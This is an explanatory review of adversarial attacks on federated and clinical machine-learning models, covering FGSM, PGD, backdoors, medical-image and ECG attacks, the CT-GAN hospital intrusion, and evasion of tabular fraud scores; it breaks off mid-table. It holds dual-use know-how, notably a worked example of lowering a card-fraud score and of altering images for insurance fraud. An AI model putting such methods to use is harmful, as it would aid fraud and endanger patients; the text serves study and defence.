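# Adversarial inputs against federated models in healthcare and finance

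## Background: federated learning and adversarial inputs up to 2019

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several organisations or devices hold, without moving the data into a common store. Hospitals can use it to build a shared model that analyses scans, and banks can use it to build one that flags fraud. An adversarial input is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a trained model give a wrong output. For example, faint noise added to a scan can make a model classify it as healthy, and a fraudster can adjust a payment's details until its risk score drops below the alarm level. Researchers developed the two subjects separately. A group working on image recognition described and named adversarial examples in 2013, and a team at Google coined the term "federated learning" in 2016. In 2019, most questions about how the two subjects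 affect each other were still open.

### How federated learning works

A trained model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, uses a small batch of examples to compute the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and then moves the parameters a small step the other way.

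Models are ordinarily trained on examples stored in one data centre. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed sending the model to the data instead. They had phones in mind, where the photos and typed messages worth learning from are private and large. They called each participating device a client and the coordinating computer the server.

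Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, runs in rounds. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each of these clients splits its own data into batches, makes one or more passes over them with ordinary gradient descent, and returns the parameters it ends up with. The server then takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

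Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total across all $K$ clients. The average becomes the new global model, and the next round starts from it.

Suppose three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 records, and after local training one parameter is 2 at the smallest hospital, 1 at the middle one and 0 at the largest. The server weights each value by the hospital's share of the records, so the global value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5. This is closer to the largest hospital's value than the unweighted average, which would be 1. The server does the same for every other parameter, and even a small image network in the 2016 experiments had 1,663,370 of them.

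McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-reading networks on separate sets of 600 images, then averaged each pair. The average was useless if the two networks had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg therefore gives the clients a common starting point in every round, and it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronised gradient descent. The drawback is that each client receives a complete working copy of the model in every round it takes part in.

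Interest soon spread from phones to institutions. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by several dozen researchers, distinguished "cross-device" federations of phones from "cross-silo" federations, typically of 2 to 100 organisations. Its examples included banks training a joint fraud detector and hospitals building better diagnostic models. These organisations are nearly always online and most take part in every round, whereas a given phone may take part only once. A bank and a shop may also hold different facts about the same customers. Joint training in that case is called vertical federated learning, and the parties exchange intermediate results instead of whole models.

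### Uneven data

Averaging works best when every client's data look like a random draw from the whole. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (IID), and federated learning researchers call uneven data "non-IID". Hospital data are uneven in most of the ways that Avent and colleagues catalogued. A cancer centre has more tumour cases than a district hospital, and two hospitals with the same patients may use different scanners. The same disease can look different in different populations, and two sets of doctors can label the same picture differently. Some hospitals are also much bigger than others.

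In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy FedAvg loses when clients hold different kinds of data. They divided three public data sets among ten clients. When the data were shuffled, FedAvg roughly matched central training. When each client held examples of only one class, accuracy fell by up to 11 percentage points on MNIST (handwritten digits), 51 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 55 on a set of spoken keywords. With two classes per client, the largest losses were about 2, 16 and 15 points, respectively.

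Their explanation is that each client drags the shared parameters towards its own mix of classes, and the average of ten such drifts is not where central training would have arrived. They called the gap weight divergence, and proved a bound on it that grows with a simple distance between a client's class mix and the population's:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{C} \lVert p^{(k)}(y=i) - p(y=i) \rVert$$

A client that has only one of ten equally common classes has a distance of 1.8, the sum of 0.9 for the class it has and 0.1 for each of the nine it lacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 81% to 78% as the distance rose from 0 to 1.08, but then dropped to 44% at 1.8.

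Hospitals see more than one diagnosis, so the 55-point figure probably overstates what a medical federation would lose from its label mix alone. But the experiment varied only the labels. Avent and colleagues observed that most experiments on synthetic uneven data did the same, splitting an ordinary data set by label, and that nobody had properly described how the data of real federations differ. The proposed remedies also suited medical federations poorly. Zhao and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 30% by giving every client a common pool worth 5% of the data, which is hard for hospitals that federate because they cannot share records. Personalised federated learning, in which each client ends with a model partly its own, avoids that problem but gives up the single model that everyone can check before use.

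### Adversarial inputs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ output a label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values in its legal range. The team could solve this problem only approximately, but for every network and sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see and produced a wrong answer. AlexNet, for example, labelled a whole column of slightly altered photographs as ostriches. Random noise is far less harmful. When the team added so much of it to images of digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced the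 accuracy of the network under attack to 0%.

Early guesses about why such a small change matters blamed the complexity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the networks are instead too close to linear. The arithmetic of a purely linear model illustrates their argument.

Suppose a model scores a scan for disease by multiplying each of its 10,000 pixels by a weight and adding up the results. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker can change each pixel by 0.02, about 5 of the 255 steps of grey in a standard image. Darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 per pixel, or 2 across all 10,000. A score of 1 therefore becomes −1. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns a score $s$ into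 a probability, so the predicted probability of disease falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

If the attacker had picked the directions at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the typical shift would have been 0.02, a hundred times smaller. In general, the shift from deliberately chosen directions is $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the change to each input value, $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values. Equally faint changes therefore produce a larger shift when the picture has more pixels.

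Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

$L$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$ with true label $y$. The attacker computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to $x$, rather than $\theta$ as in training, keeps only the sign of each entry, and changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, one such step left the digits readable to people but gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger network an error rate of 89.4%.

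A single step relies on the loss rising in a straight line. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

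The step size is $\alpha$, the set of allowed changes is $S$, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the result back whenever a step leaves that set. The attack usually starts from a random point near the original. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 such points and found that the final losses were nearly all alike. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients would have trouble finding much stronger adversarial inputs, but did not rule out that such inputs exist.

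The limit $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget, and interpreting it requires knowing which norm measures the size of the change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the worked example, the same change has an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.02 and an $L_2$ norm of 2. Interpreting the budget also requires knowing the scale of the values. Mądry and colleagues allowed 0.3 on digits with pixels from 0 to 1, and 8 on photographs with pixels from 0 to 255, which is about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

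A norm is used as a proxy for whether a person would notice a change, but it is sometimes a poor one. Rotating a picture slightly can change many pixels by a large amount and fool a model, while a person still recognizes the picture. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) left the choice of allowed changes to each field of application. For a loan application, it is unclear what counts as a small change, because an applicant can alter some entries freely and others hardly at all.

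### Access and transfer

FGSM and PGD both require the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's parameters. An attacker who has the parameters works in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs, or train a substitute model and attack that. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the network's design but not its parameters. Avent and colleagues added a case specific to federated learning, the "stale" white box, in which the attacker is a client that received the model in an earlier round and has an outdated copy.

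Attacks that use a substitute model work because adversarial inputs made on one model tend to fool others, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this at the outset, even between networks that shared no training images, but the rate varied widely. Among their six models for classifying digits, a second model misclassified between 2% and 87% of the altered digits, depending on the pair.

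Tsipras and colleagues suggested that attacks may transfer between models because standard training uses every feature that is even weakly correlated with the label. Two models trained on samples from the same population will rely on the same weakly correlated features, so an attacker who pushes all of those features in the wrong direction harms both models. If that is right, hospitals that train on similar patients should expect attacks on one hospital's model to work on another's. An attacker who participates in a federation does not need to rely on transfer, because the server has already sent them the model.

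### Adversarial training and its price

The defence that has lasted is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that gives the highest loss on an example drawn from the data $D$. The defender chooses parameters that minimize the average of these worst-case losses, which is the outer minimum. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch, updates the parameters on the altered batch, and repeats.

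The quality of the inner attack decides what the defence is worth. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM inputs and cut their network's error on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets a network trained this way merely adapts to FGSM and has no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD inputs did better. Their defended CIFAR-10 network had these accuracies, with a budget of 8:

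| Inputs to the defended network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD, made on an undefended copy | 86.0% |
| 7-step PGD, made on a separately trained defended copy | 64.2% |
| 7-step PGD, made on the network itself | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD, made on the network itself | 45.8% |

The first row gives clean accuracy, and each of the others gives robust accuracy against one stated attack. The three middle rows use the same number of steps, so the difference between them comes mostly from the attacker's access to the model. An outsider using an undefended substitute has almost no effect on this network, while an attacker with its actual parameters makes it fail half the time.

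Adversarial training with $K$ PGD steps takes roughly $K+1$ times the computation of ordinary training, because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reported that seven-step training on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training. Their faster method replays each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the parameters and the perturbation. It took 785 minutes and gave about the same robust accuracy as seven-step training, near 46%.

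The method was "free" only relative to a slow baseline. *Fast is better than free* (2020) pointed out that it still needed over ten hours for a task that ordinary training can finish in minutes. Training with FGSM, the faster one-step attack, is not a safe alternative, since *SORA* (2026) still lists it as prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network stays accurate on one-step attacks but loses its resistance to stronger ones.

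Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, Shafahi and colleagues saw a fall from 78.8% to 59.9%. In a diagnostic model, a similar drop would mean more wrong diagnoses even when no one is attacking it.

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case where the loss is unavoidable. One feature agrees with the true label 95% of the time, and a small perturbation cannot flip it. Many other features are each only weakly informative, with an average value of $+\eta$ for one label and $-\eta$ for the other, but their combined average predicts the label correctly more than 99% of the time. An attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ per feature can shift every weak feature to where it would lie for the wrong label, which reduces the accuracy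 of a classifier that relies on them to below 1%. In this setting, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data it is trained on. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The proof concerns an invented distribution, and whether scans or transactions resemble it is an empirical question. In the paper's experiments on real images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, apparently because it acts like extra data. With more examples, it lowered clean accuracy. A small hospital might in principle have little enough data to benefit.

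Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into natural error, which is the model's ordinary mistakes, and boundary error, which comes from inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, makes the trade-off adjustable by letting the trainer set the weight on boundary error. Someone must still decide how many extra ordinary mistakes to accept for a given amount of protection.

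### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and privacy attacks

Everything so far concerns evasion, in which the attacker alters a finished model's inputs but not its parameters. Federated models also face other attacks, and the names are easy to mix up. Suppose several hospitals have trained a joint model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays.

In an evasion attack, someone adds a faint pattern to one patient's X-ray and the model reports clear lungs. In a poisoning attack, a hospital swaps labels in its training data or tampers with the update it sends to the server, which makes the global model worse for everyone. A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. The hospital adds a small white square to some of its pneumonia images and labels them "clear". The trained model then works normally, except that it reports X-rays with such a square as clear. In a privacy attack, a hospital studies the shared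 model to work out whether a particular person was another hospital's patient, and it may do this while following the training rules exactly.

A backdoor attack resembles evasion at the moment of use, since the attacker alters an image in both cases. But the white square works only because somebody corrupted the training beforehand, whereas an evasion attacker has to find a weakness left by honest training. Avent and colleagues use "targeted attack" to mean a backdoor, while in the literature on adversarial inputs the term means an attack that aims at a particular wrong label.

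An attacker can also combine the categories. For example, they might poison the training process to weaken a model's adversarial training, which would make evasion easier once the model is in use.

### The 2019 survey on evasion

Avent and colleagues discussed evasion briefly in their survey. They granted that using a finished model is much the same whether or not its training was federated, but federation changes who holds the parameters. A company that trains a model in its own data centre can keep the parameters to itself, which limits attackers to black-box methods. In federated learning, the server broadcasts the model for training, so any malicious client may have it. They concluded that federated learning increases the need for defences against white-box evasion. Their argument applies most strongly to hospitals and banks, because in a small federation whose members join every round,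 each member has a current copy of the model.

Adversarial training was the obvious defence, since many of the other proposals had turned out to offer only superficial protection. According to the survey, it would probably not carry over easily to federated learning. A model may need many passes over the data to gain much robustness, but a federation of phones may see each example only a few times. Generating the adversarial inputs also strains a phone's memory and battery, even with shortcuts like that of Shafahi and colleagues. Hospitals with their own servers can handle both problems more easily, though the extra computation still costs money.

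Two further doubts concern the data, and institutions cannot resolve them by spending more money. Researchers had developed adversarial training mainly for IID data, and in 2019 it was unclear how it would perform on non-IID data. It also tends to protect only against the type of alteration used in training, so the choice of norm and perturbation budget $\epsilon$ matters. That choice is difficult even with access to all the data. In a federation, whoever fixes $\epsilon$ must do so before training starts, without having seen the other hospitals' scans or knowing how large a change in them a radiologist would overlook.

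## Clinical models under attack and the harm of a wrong output, 2018 onwards

Most early work on adversarial inputs used digits and everyday photographs. From 2018, researchers tried the same attacks on models that classify retinal photographs, X-rays, pictures of moles and electrocardiograms. They trained these models on data held in one place, and experiments on federated medical models began only in 2023. The earlier results are still relevant to federations because they show how much an attacker gains from having a model's parameters, which every hospital in a federation has.

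### Retina, chest and skin images

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three classifiers modelled on well-known published systems. One was trained to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough to need referral, another to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays, and the third to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. All three started from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

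The team ran 20 steps of PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.02. In the black-box test, they made the altered images on a separately trained network of the same design. They also tried adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that cover part of a picture and work on any image. As a control, they pasted in patches made from the real images that the model had assigned most confidently to the wrong class. The accuracies were:

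| Inputs | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each model chooses between two answers, so guessing would give an accuracy far above 0%. An attacker who had the model's parameters could dictate the diagnosis. On skin images, the PGD attack lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points more with the parameters than with a substitute network, but on retinal images the substitute worked almost as well.

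In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked models for the same three tasks with much smaller changes. White-box PGD with a budget of 1/255 cut accuracy to 0% on the retinal and chest images and to 0.4% on the skin images. They had scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1. If the budget refers to that scale, it is half of one brightness step in a standard 8-bit image. Such a file can't record a change that small, so an attacker who had to save the altered image in that format would need a slightly larger one.

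They concluded that medical models are easier to fool than models that classify everyday photographs, where attacks often need perturbations larger than 8/255. The comparison is a little unfair because the 8/255 figure is for attacks that aim at one specific wrong label among many, whereas a two-class model has only one wrong label.

Their explanation is more persuasive. They plotted the loss around individual images and found that it rose much more steeply for the medical ones. They attributed this mainly to the use of networks designed for large collections of everyday photographs, which have far more parameters than a simple medical question needs. Rich biological textures may also make the output sensitive to areas of the image that are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

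### Heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line. Ordinary PGD adds small square steps to that line, which no heart would produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, avoided this by optimising a raw signal $\theta$ and adding only a smoothed version of it to the trace $x$:

$$x' = x + \frac{G_1 * \theta + G_2 * \theta + \dots + G_5 * \theta}{5}$$

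Here $x'$ is the altered trace. Each $G$ is a bell-shaped set of weights, and $*$ replaces each point of $\theta$ with a weighted average of the points around it. The five sets are 5 to 19 points wide. The attack used 40 steps of PGD on $\theta$, with a budget of 10 in the units of the input signal.

The team attacked a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition to classify single-lead ECG recordings, the type that a smartwatch makes. The network sorted them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise with 88% accuracy. The attack changed the diagnosis on 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the team tried to make the network output "normal", since a missed diagnosis may raise the patient's risk of stroke.

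Two specialists then compared 250 altered traces with their originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 of the pairs belonged to the same class. They correctly picked the altered trace out of a pair 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 95% for traces altered with ordinary PGD. *Nature Medicine* published the work as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

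In a similar test reported in *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists also gave altered traces the same labels as the originals. They thought instrument noise might explain the small differences. But *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) pointed out that the early ECG attacks took place entirely in software. Getting the same signal into a real recording is harder.

### What an outsider needs to know

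The black-box figures from 2018 came from attacks by an unusually well-informed outsider, who had the victim model's network design and training data. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) varied these assumptions for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node slides. Their attacker could not see the victim model's parameters or query it.

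To choose a budget for how much each pixel could change, they tried six values between 0.01 and 0.06 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1 and judged the results by eye. They settled on 0.02, or about two and a half brightness steps. This was the largest change that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image, although it was already visible on X-rays. A single budget for a federation with several kinds of scanner would also produce changes that are easier to see in some images than in others.

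The table below gives the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over two attacks (FGSM and PGD) and two network designs. For a two-class model, AUC is the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the model ranks every pair in the wrong order.

| Victim and substitute | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
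| Victim pre-trained on ImageNet, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pre-trained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Only the victim pre-trained, same design | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Victim started from random parameters, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both started from random parameters, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Pre-training on ImageNet is common in medicine because it often improves accuracy. It improved accuracy most on retinal images, where it made attacks transfer almost perfectly between networks. On lymph-node slides, it did not improve accuracy, and attacks transferred less well between pre-trained networks than between randomly initialized ones.

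Attacks between networks of the same design became substantially weaker when Bortsova and colleagues trained the substitute on different patients from the same data set. Tsipras and colleagues had suggested that models trained on similar populations share weaknesses. The results are compatible with that, but a substitute trained on the same population was clearly less useful to the attacker than one trained on the same records.

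Bortsova and colleagues advised developers not to rely only on standard networks and public data, and not to disclose their designs. Training on private hospital data would therefore give a federated model some protection from outsiders, but none from a member of the federation.

### Detecting altered images

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks on medical images were easy to detect. A simple classifier trained on the activations in the network's second-to-last layer separated altered from unaltered images with an AUC above 98% for all four attacks they tried. On everyday photographs, comparable detectors often fell below 80% against some attacks. Their explanation is that a medical network normally responds to a small region around the lesion, and an attack shifts that response to unrelated parts of the image, which makes the activations stand out.

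However, all four were standard attacks, which push the diagnosis in the wrong direction without trying to keep the activations normal. Bortsova and colleagues cautioned that most defences work only against some attacks, or fail once the attacker knows about them. A member of a federation would probably know about a shared detector. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented an attack that focuses on the lesion itself and is intended to transfer well. Such an attack might cause less of the distortion outside the lesion that Ma and colleagues relied on.

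### From a wrong output to harm

These experiments measured wrong outputs rather than injuries to patients. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reported that changing one pixel could turn a healthy result into a diseased one or the reverse, and warned of delayed treatment, wrong medicines and deaths. Whether these predicted harms occur depends on who acts on the output and whether anyone else looks at the image.

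In a missed finding, the model reports a diseased retina as healthy and the patient goes without treatment. Finlayson and colleagues imagined a rule that obliges insurers to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms the disease. Under that rule, an insurer could alter mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations it pays for without changing its policy. Someone who wanted to injure a particular patient could alter that patient's images in the same way.

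An ophthalmologist who examined the altered photograph would still see the disease, because the attack leaves the visible signs in place. But in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first image-analysis algorithm that can make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. If nobody else examines the image, the error will probably go unnoticed. Errors in borderline cases are also hard to catch, since specialists disagree about those cases.

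A wrong output can lead to needless treatment, as when a model calls a harmless mole malignant and a surgeon removes it. US dermatologists usually earn a fee for each procedure, so the clinician may profit from the error and have no reason to report it. As an example of this motive, Finlayson and colleagues cited a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

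If software sorts a radiologist's reading list by urgency, an altered image could delay a patient's care. An altered X-ray of a collapsed lung could drop to the bottom of the list, while an altered normal one could jump to the top. The radiologist would probably read both correctly, but the patient with the collapsed lung might have waited hours for urgent care. A malicious outsider might want the delay, and a patient or clinic might want the earlier reading. The studies above did not test this kind of attack.

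Clinics and drug companies could alter medical images for financial gain. An insurer might run a photograph of a mole through a melanoma classifier before paying to have the mole removed, and a clinic could alter the photograph to get the payment approved. A company testing a cancer drug could alter the scans taken after treatment so that a model measures smaller tumours. The altered scans would look normal even if the company later published them. In both cases the treating doctor may never see the wrong output, because it goes to the insurer or the regulator.

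### Why not falsify the record instead?

Anyone who can alter a scan may also be able to alter the patient's record or the radiologist's report, which would be simpler and would work whether or not the hospital uses a model. According to Medical Xpress (2020), Han's team acknowledged that a hacker would need direct access to an ECG device's data, and that this was unlikely in practice.

Access to hospital scans may be easier to get. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested the security of a hospital's radiology department with its permission. They waited one night until cleaners opened the doors, then hid a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the imaging network. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could control it from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. The device intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the network had sent without effective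 encryption. Within ten minutes they also had the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff.

The team exploited this access without adversarial noise, training one neural network to add lung tumours to CT scans and another to remove them. Three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and declared 94% of those with removed tumours healthy. Even after learning of the tampering, they misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. A leading AI model for lung-cancer screening misdiagnosed every patient whose scans had been altered.

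Bortsova and colleagues considered adversarial noise the more feasible method, because a small enough change always looks realistic, whereas convincing fake anatomy is difficult to produce and may need a lot of training data. But Mirsky and colleagues produced it with a free set of 888 scans and 26 hours of training per network on one graphics card. For an intruder who wants to harm a patient, the objection seems right, because fake anatomy fools the doctor as well as the model, and stolen passwords may also give access to the records.

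The objection is much weaker against someone who submits images legitimately but does not control the decision. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues described how fraud might escalate. A dermatologist who wants payment for an unnecessary operation can simply claim that a mole is malignant. If the insurer demands a photograph and runs it through a classifier, the dermatologist can send one of another patient's melanoma. The insurer can then check that the picture comes from the right patient, since retinas, X-rays and skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarial input becomes useful at this stage because it shows the right patient's mole and still gets the answer the dermatologist wants, without breaking into a network.

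If the insurer used a global model that the dermatologist's own hospital had helped to train, the attack could even be white-box.

This argument depends on insurers using such classifiers to decide claims. In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues called this "seemingly inevitable", and in 2019 they wrote that many insurers were starting to ask for images and text as proof. Without such a check, a fraudster can bill for a more expensive service than the one performed, which is known as upcoding. Upcoding was already rampant, and medical fraud as a whole was worth about $250 billion. Adversarial inputs are worth the trouble only once insurers have blocked these easier kinds of fraud.

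In March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that advanced adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of them worked, also said that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research. Han, Ma, Bortsova and their colleagues all ran their attacks on public data sets rather than real clinical systems.

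A real attack could also go unnoticed. Finlayson and colleagues proposed that imaging devices store a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each picture when they capture it, so that investigators could later check whether anyone had changed the file. The check would not expose an adversarial patch stuck to the camera lens, or a dermatologist who angled the camera to get the desired answer, because the original file would already contain the manipulation.

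## Fraud and credit models under attack, 2019 onwards

Fraud and credit models usually take tables as input rather than images. Each row is a payment or loan application, with fields such as the amount, the time of day or the applicant's income. Payers and loan applicants supply many of these values themselves, so an attacker can often alter the input without breaking into a network.

Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, tested how small changes to the information borrowers report could alter the grade a model gave their loans. To their knowledge, this was the first study of adversarial attacks on deep learning in financial services. Most of the research came in 2019 or later, and much of it concerned how to adapt methods designed for images.

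### How records differ from images

An attacker can make any pixel in an image slightly lighter or darker and still have a valid picture, but an altered record must satisfy stricter constraints. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, describes these constraints. Some fields, such as date of birth, are fixed. Every field has a type and a range, so an age must be a plausible whole number and a yes/no field must be 0 or 1. Fields also depend on one another. If total debt is the sum of mortgage and card debt, an applicant who understates the card debt must lower the total as well.

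Defining a small change is also harder. Switching "employed" to "unemployed" alters one field but describes a very different applicant, while a large change to a minor field may not matter to anyone. The relevant test is whether an analyst would find the altered record plausible.

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, wrote the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation problem:

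$$\min_{r} \; d(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = s, \;\; f(x+r) = t \neq s, \;\; x + r \in A$$

The model $f$ gives the original record $x$ the answer $s$, for example "refuse", and the attacker wants to make a change $r$ that turns the answer into $t$, "accept". The function $d$ measures how noticeable $r$ is, and $A$ is the set of valid records. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the same kind of problem for images, but for tables most of the effort goes into defining $d$ and $A$.

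Many financial models are also built from decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the amount is above 500, and the model adds up the results of many trees. A tiny change to the amount usually doesn't change the result of any test, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and FGSM and PGD can't use it to choose how to change the input.

### A toy fraud score

Suppose a bank scores card payments with this formula:

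$$\text{logit} = -1 + 0.004 \times \text{amount} + 1.2 \times \text{night} - 0.5 \times \text{earlier purchases}$$

"Night" is 1 for a payment at night and 0 otherwise, and the last field counts the card's earlier purchases at the same merchant. The score is the logistic function of the logit. The table shows what happens when a fraudster with a stolen card changes one thing at a time:

| Payment | Logit | Score |
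|---|---|---|
| 900 at night, no earlier purchases | 3.8 | 0.98 |
| 900 by day, no earlier purchases | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| 300 by day, no earlier purchases | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 300 by day, two earlier purchases | −0.8 | 0.31 |

FGSM would change every field by the same amount. With a budget of 0.5, it would produce a payment of 899.50 with a night-time indicator of 0.5 and a count of 0.5 earlier purchases. A real payment could not have those last two values, and the score would still be 0.95.

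A real fraudster can change some fields more easily than others. The fraudster loses nothing by waiting until morning, but gives up 600 by cutting the amount. The bank computes the purchase count, so the fraudster cannot edit it, but can raise it by making two cheap purchases first. After that, two further payments of 300 would score only 0.21 and 0.14, so the fraudster could still take 900 in total. A bank could make this harder by adding a field that counts the card's recent payments.

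The three payments of 300 are still fraud, but the true label is less clear in lending. An applicant who pays off a debt before applying has changed the input and become a safer borrower. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite Kireev and colleagues, who argue that a change in the true label does not matter for tabular data, because the threat is real whenever an attacker achieves their aim with a feasible record.

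### Changing what the analyst ignores

Ballet and colleagues imagined a bank customer who lies on a loan application. An analyst will check the stated income carefully but hardly look at the number of pets. If the model gives pets any weight, the customer should lie about those. The team therefore weighted each change by the importance $v$ of its field to an expert:

$$d_v(r) = \lVert r \odot v \rVert_p^2$$

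The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each entry of $r$ by the matching entry of $v$. Before squaring, a change of 0.1 to a field with importance 0.9 contributes 0.09, while a change of 0.5 to a field with importance 0.05 contributes 0.025.

The LowProFool attack uses gradient descent to move a record towards the answer the attacker wants, while penalising noticeable changes and clipping each field to the range found in the data. It was tested on neural networks trained on four public credit data sets, using 250 records from each. The comparison attacks were FGSM and DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary. The success rate is the share of all test records whose predicted class changed.

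| Data set | LowProFool success | DeepFool success | FGSM success | Weighted change, LowProFool | Weighted change, DeepFool |
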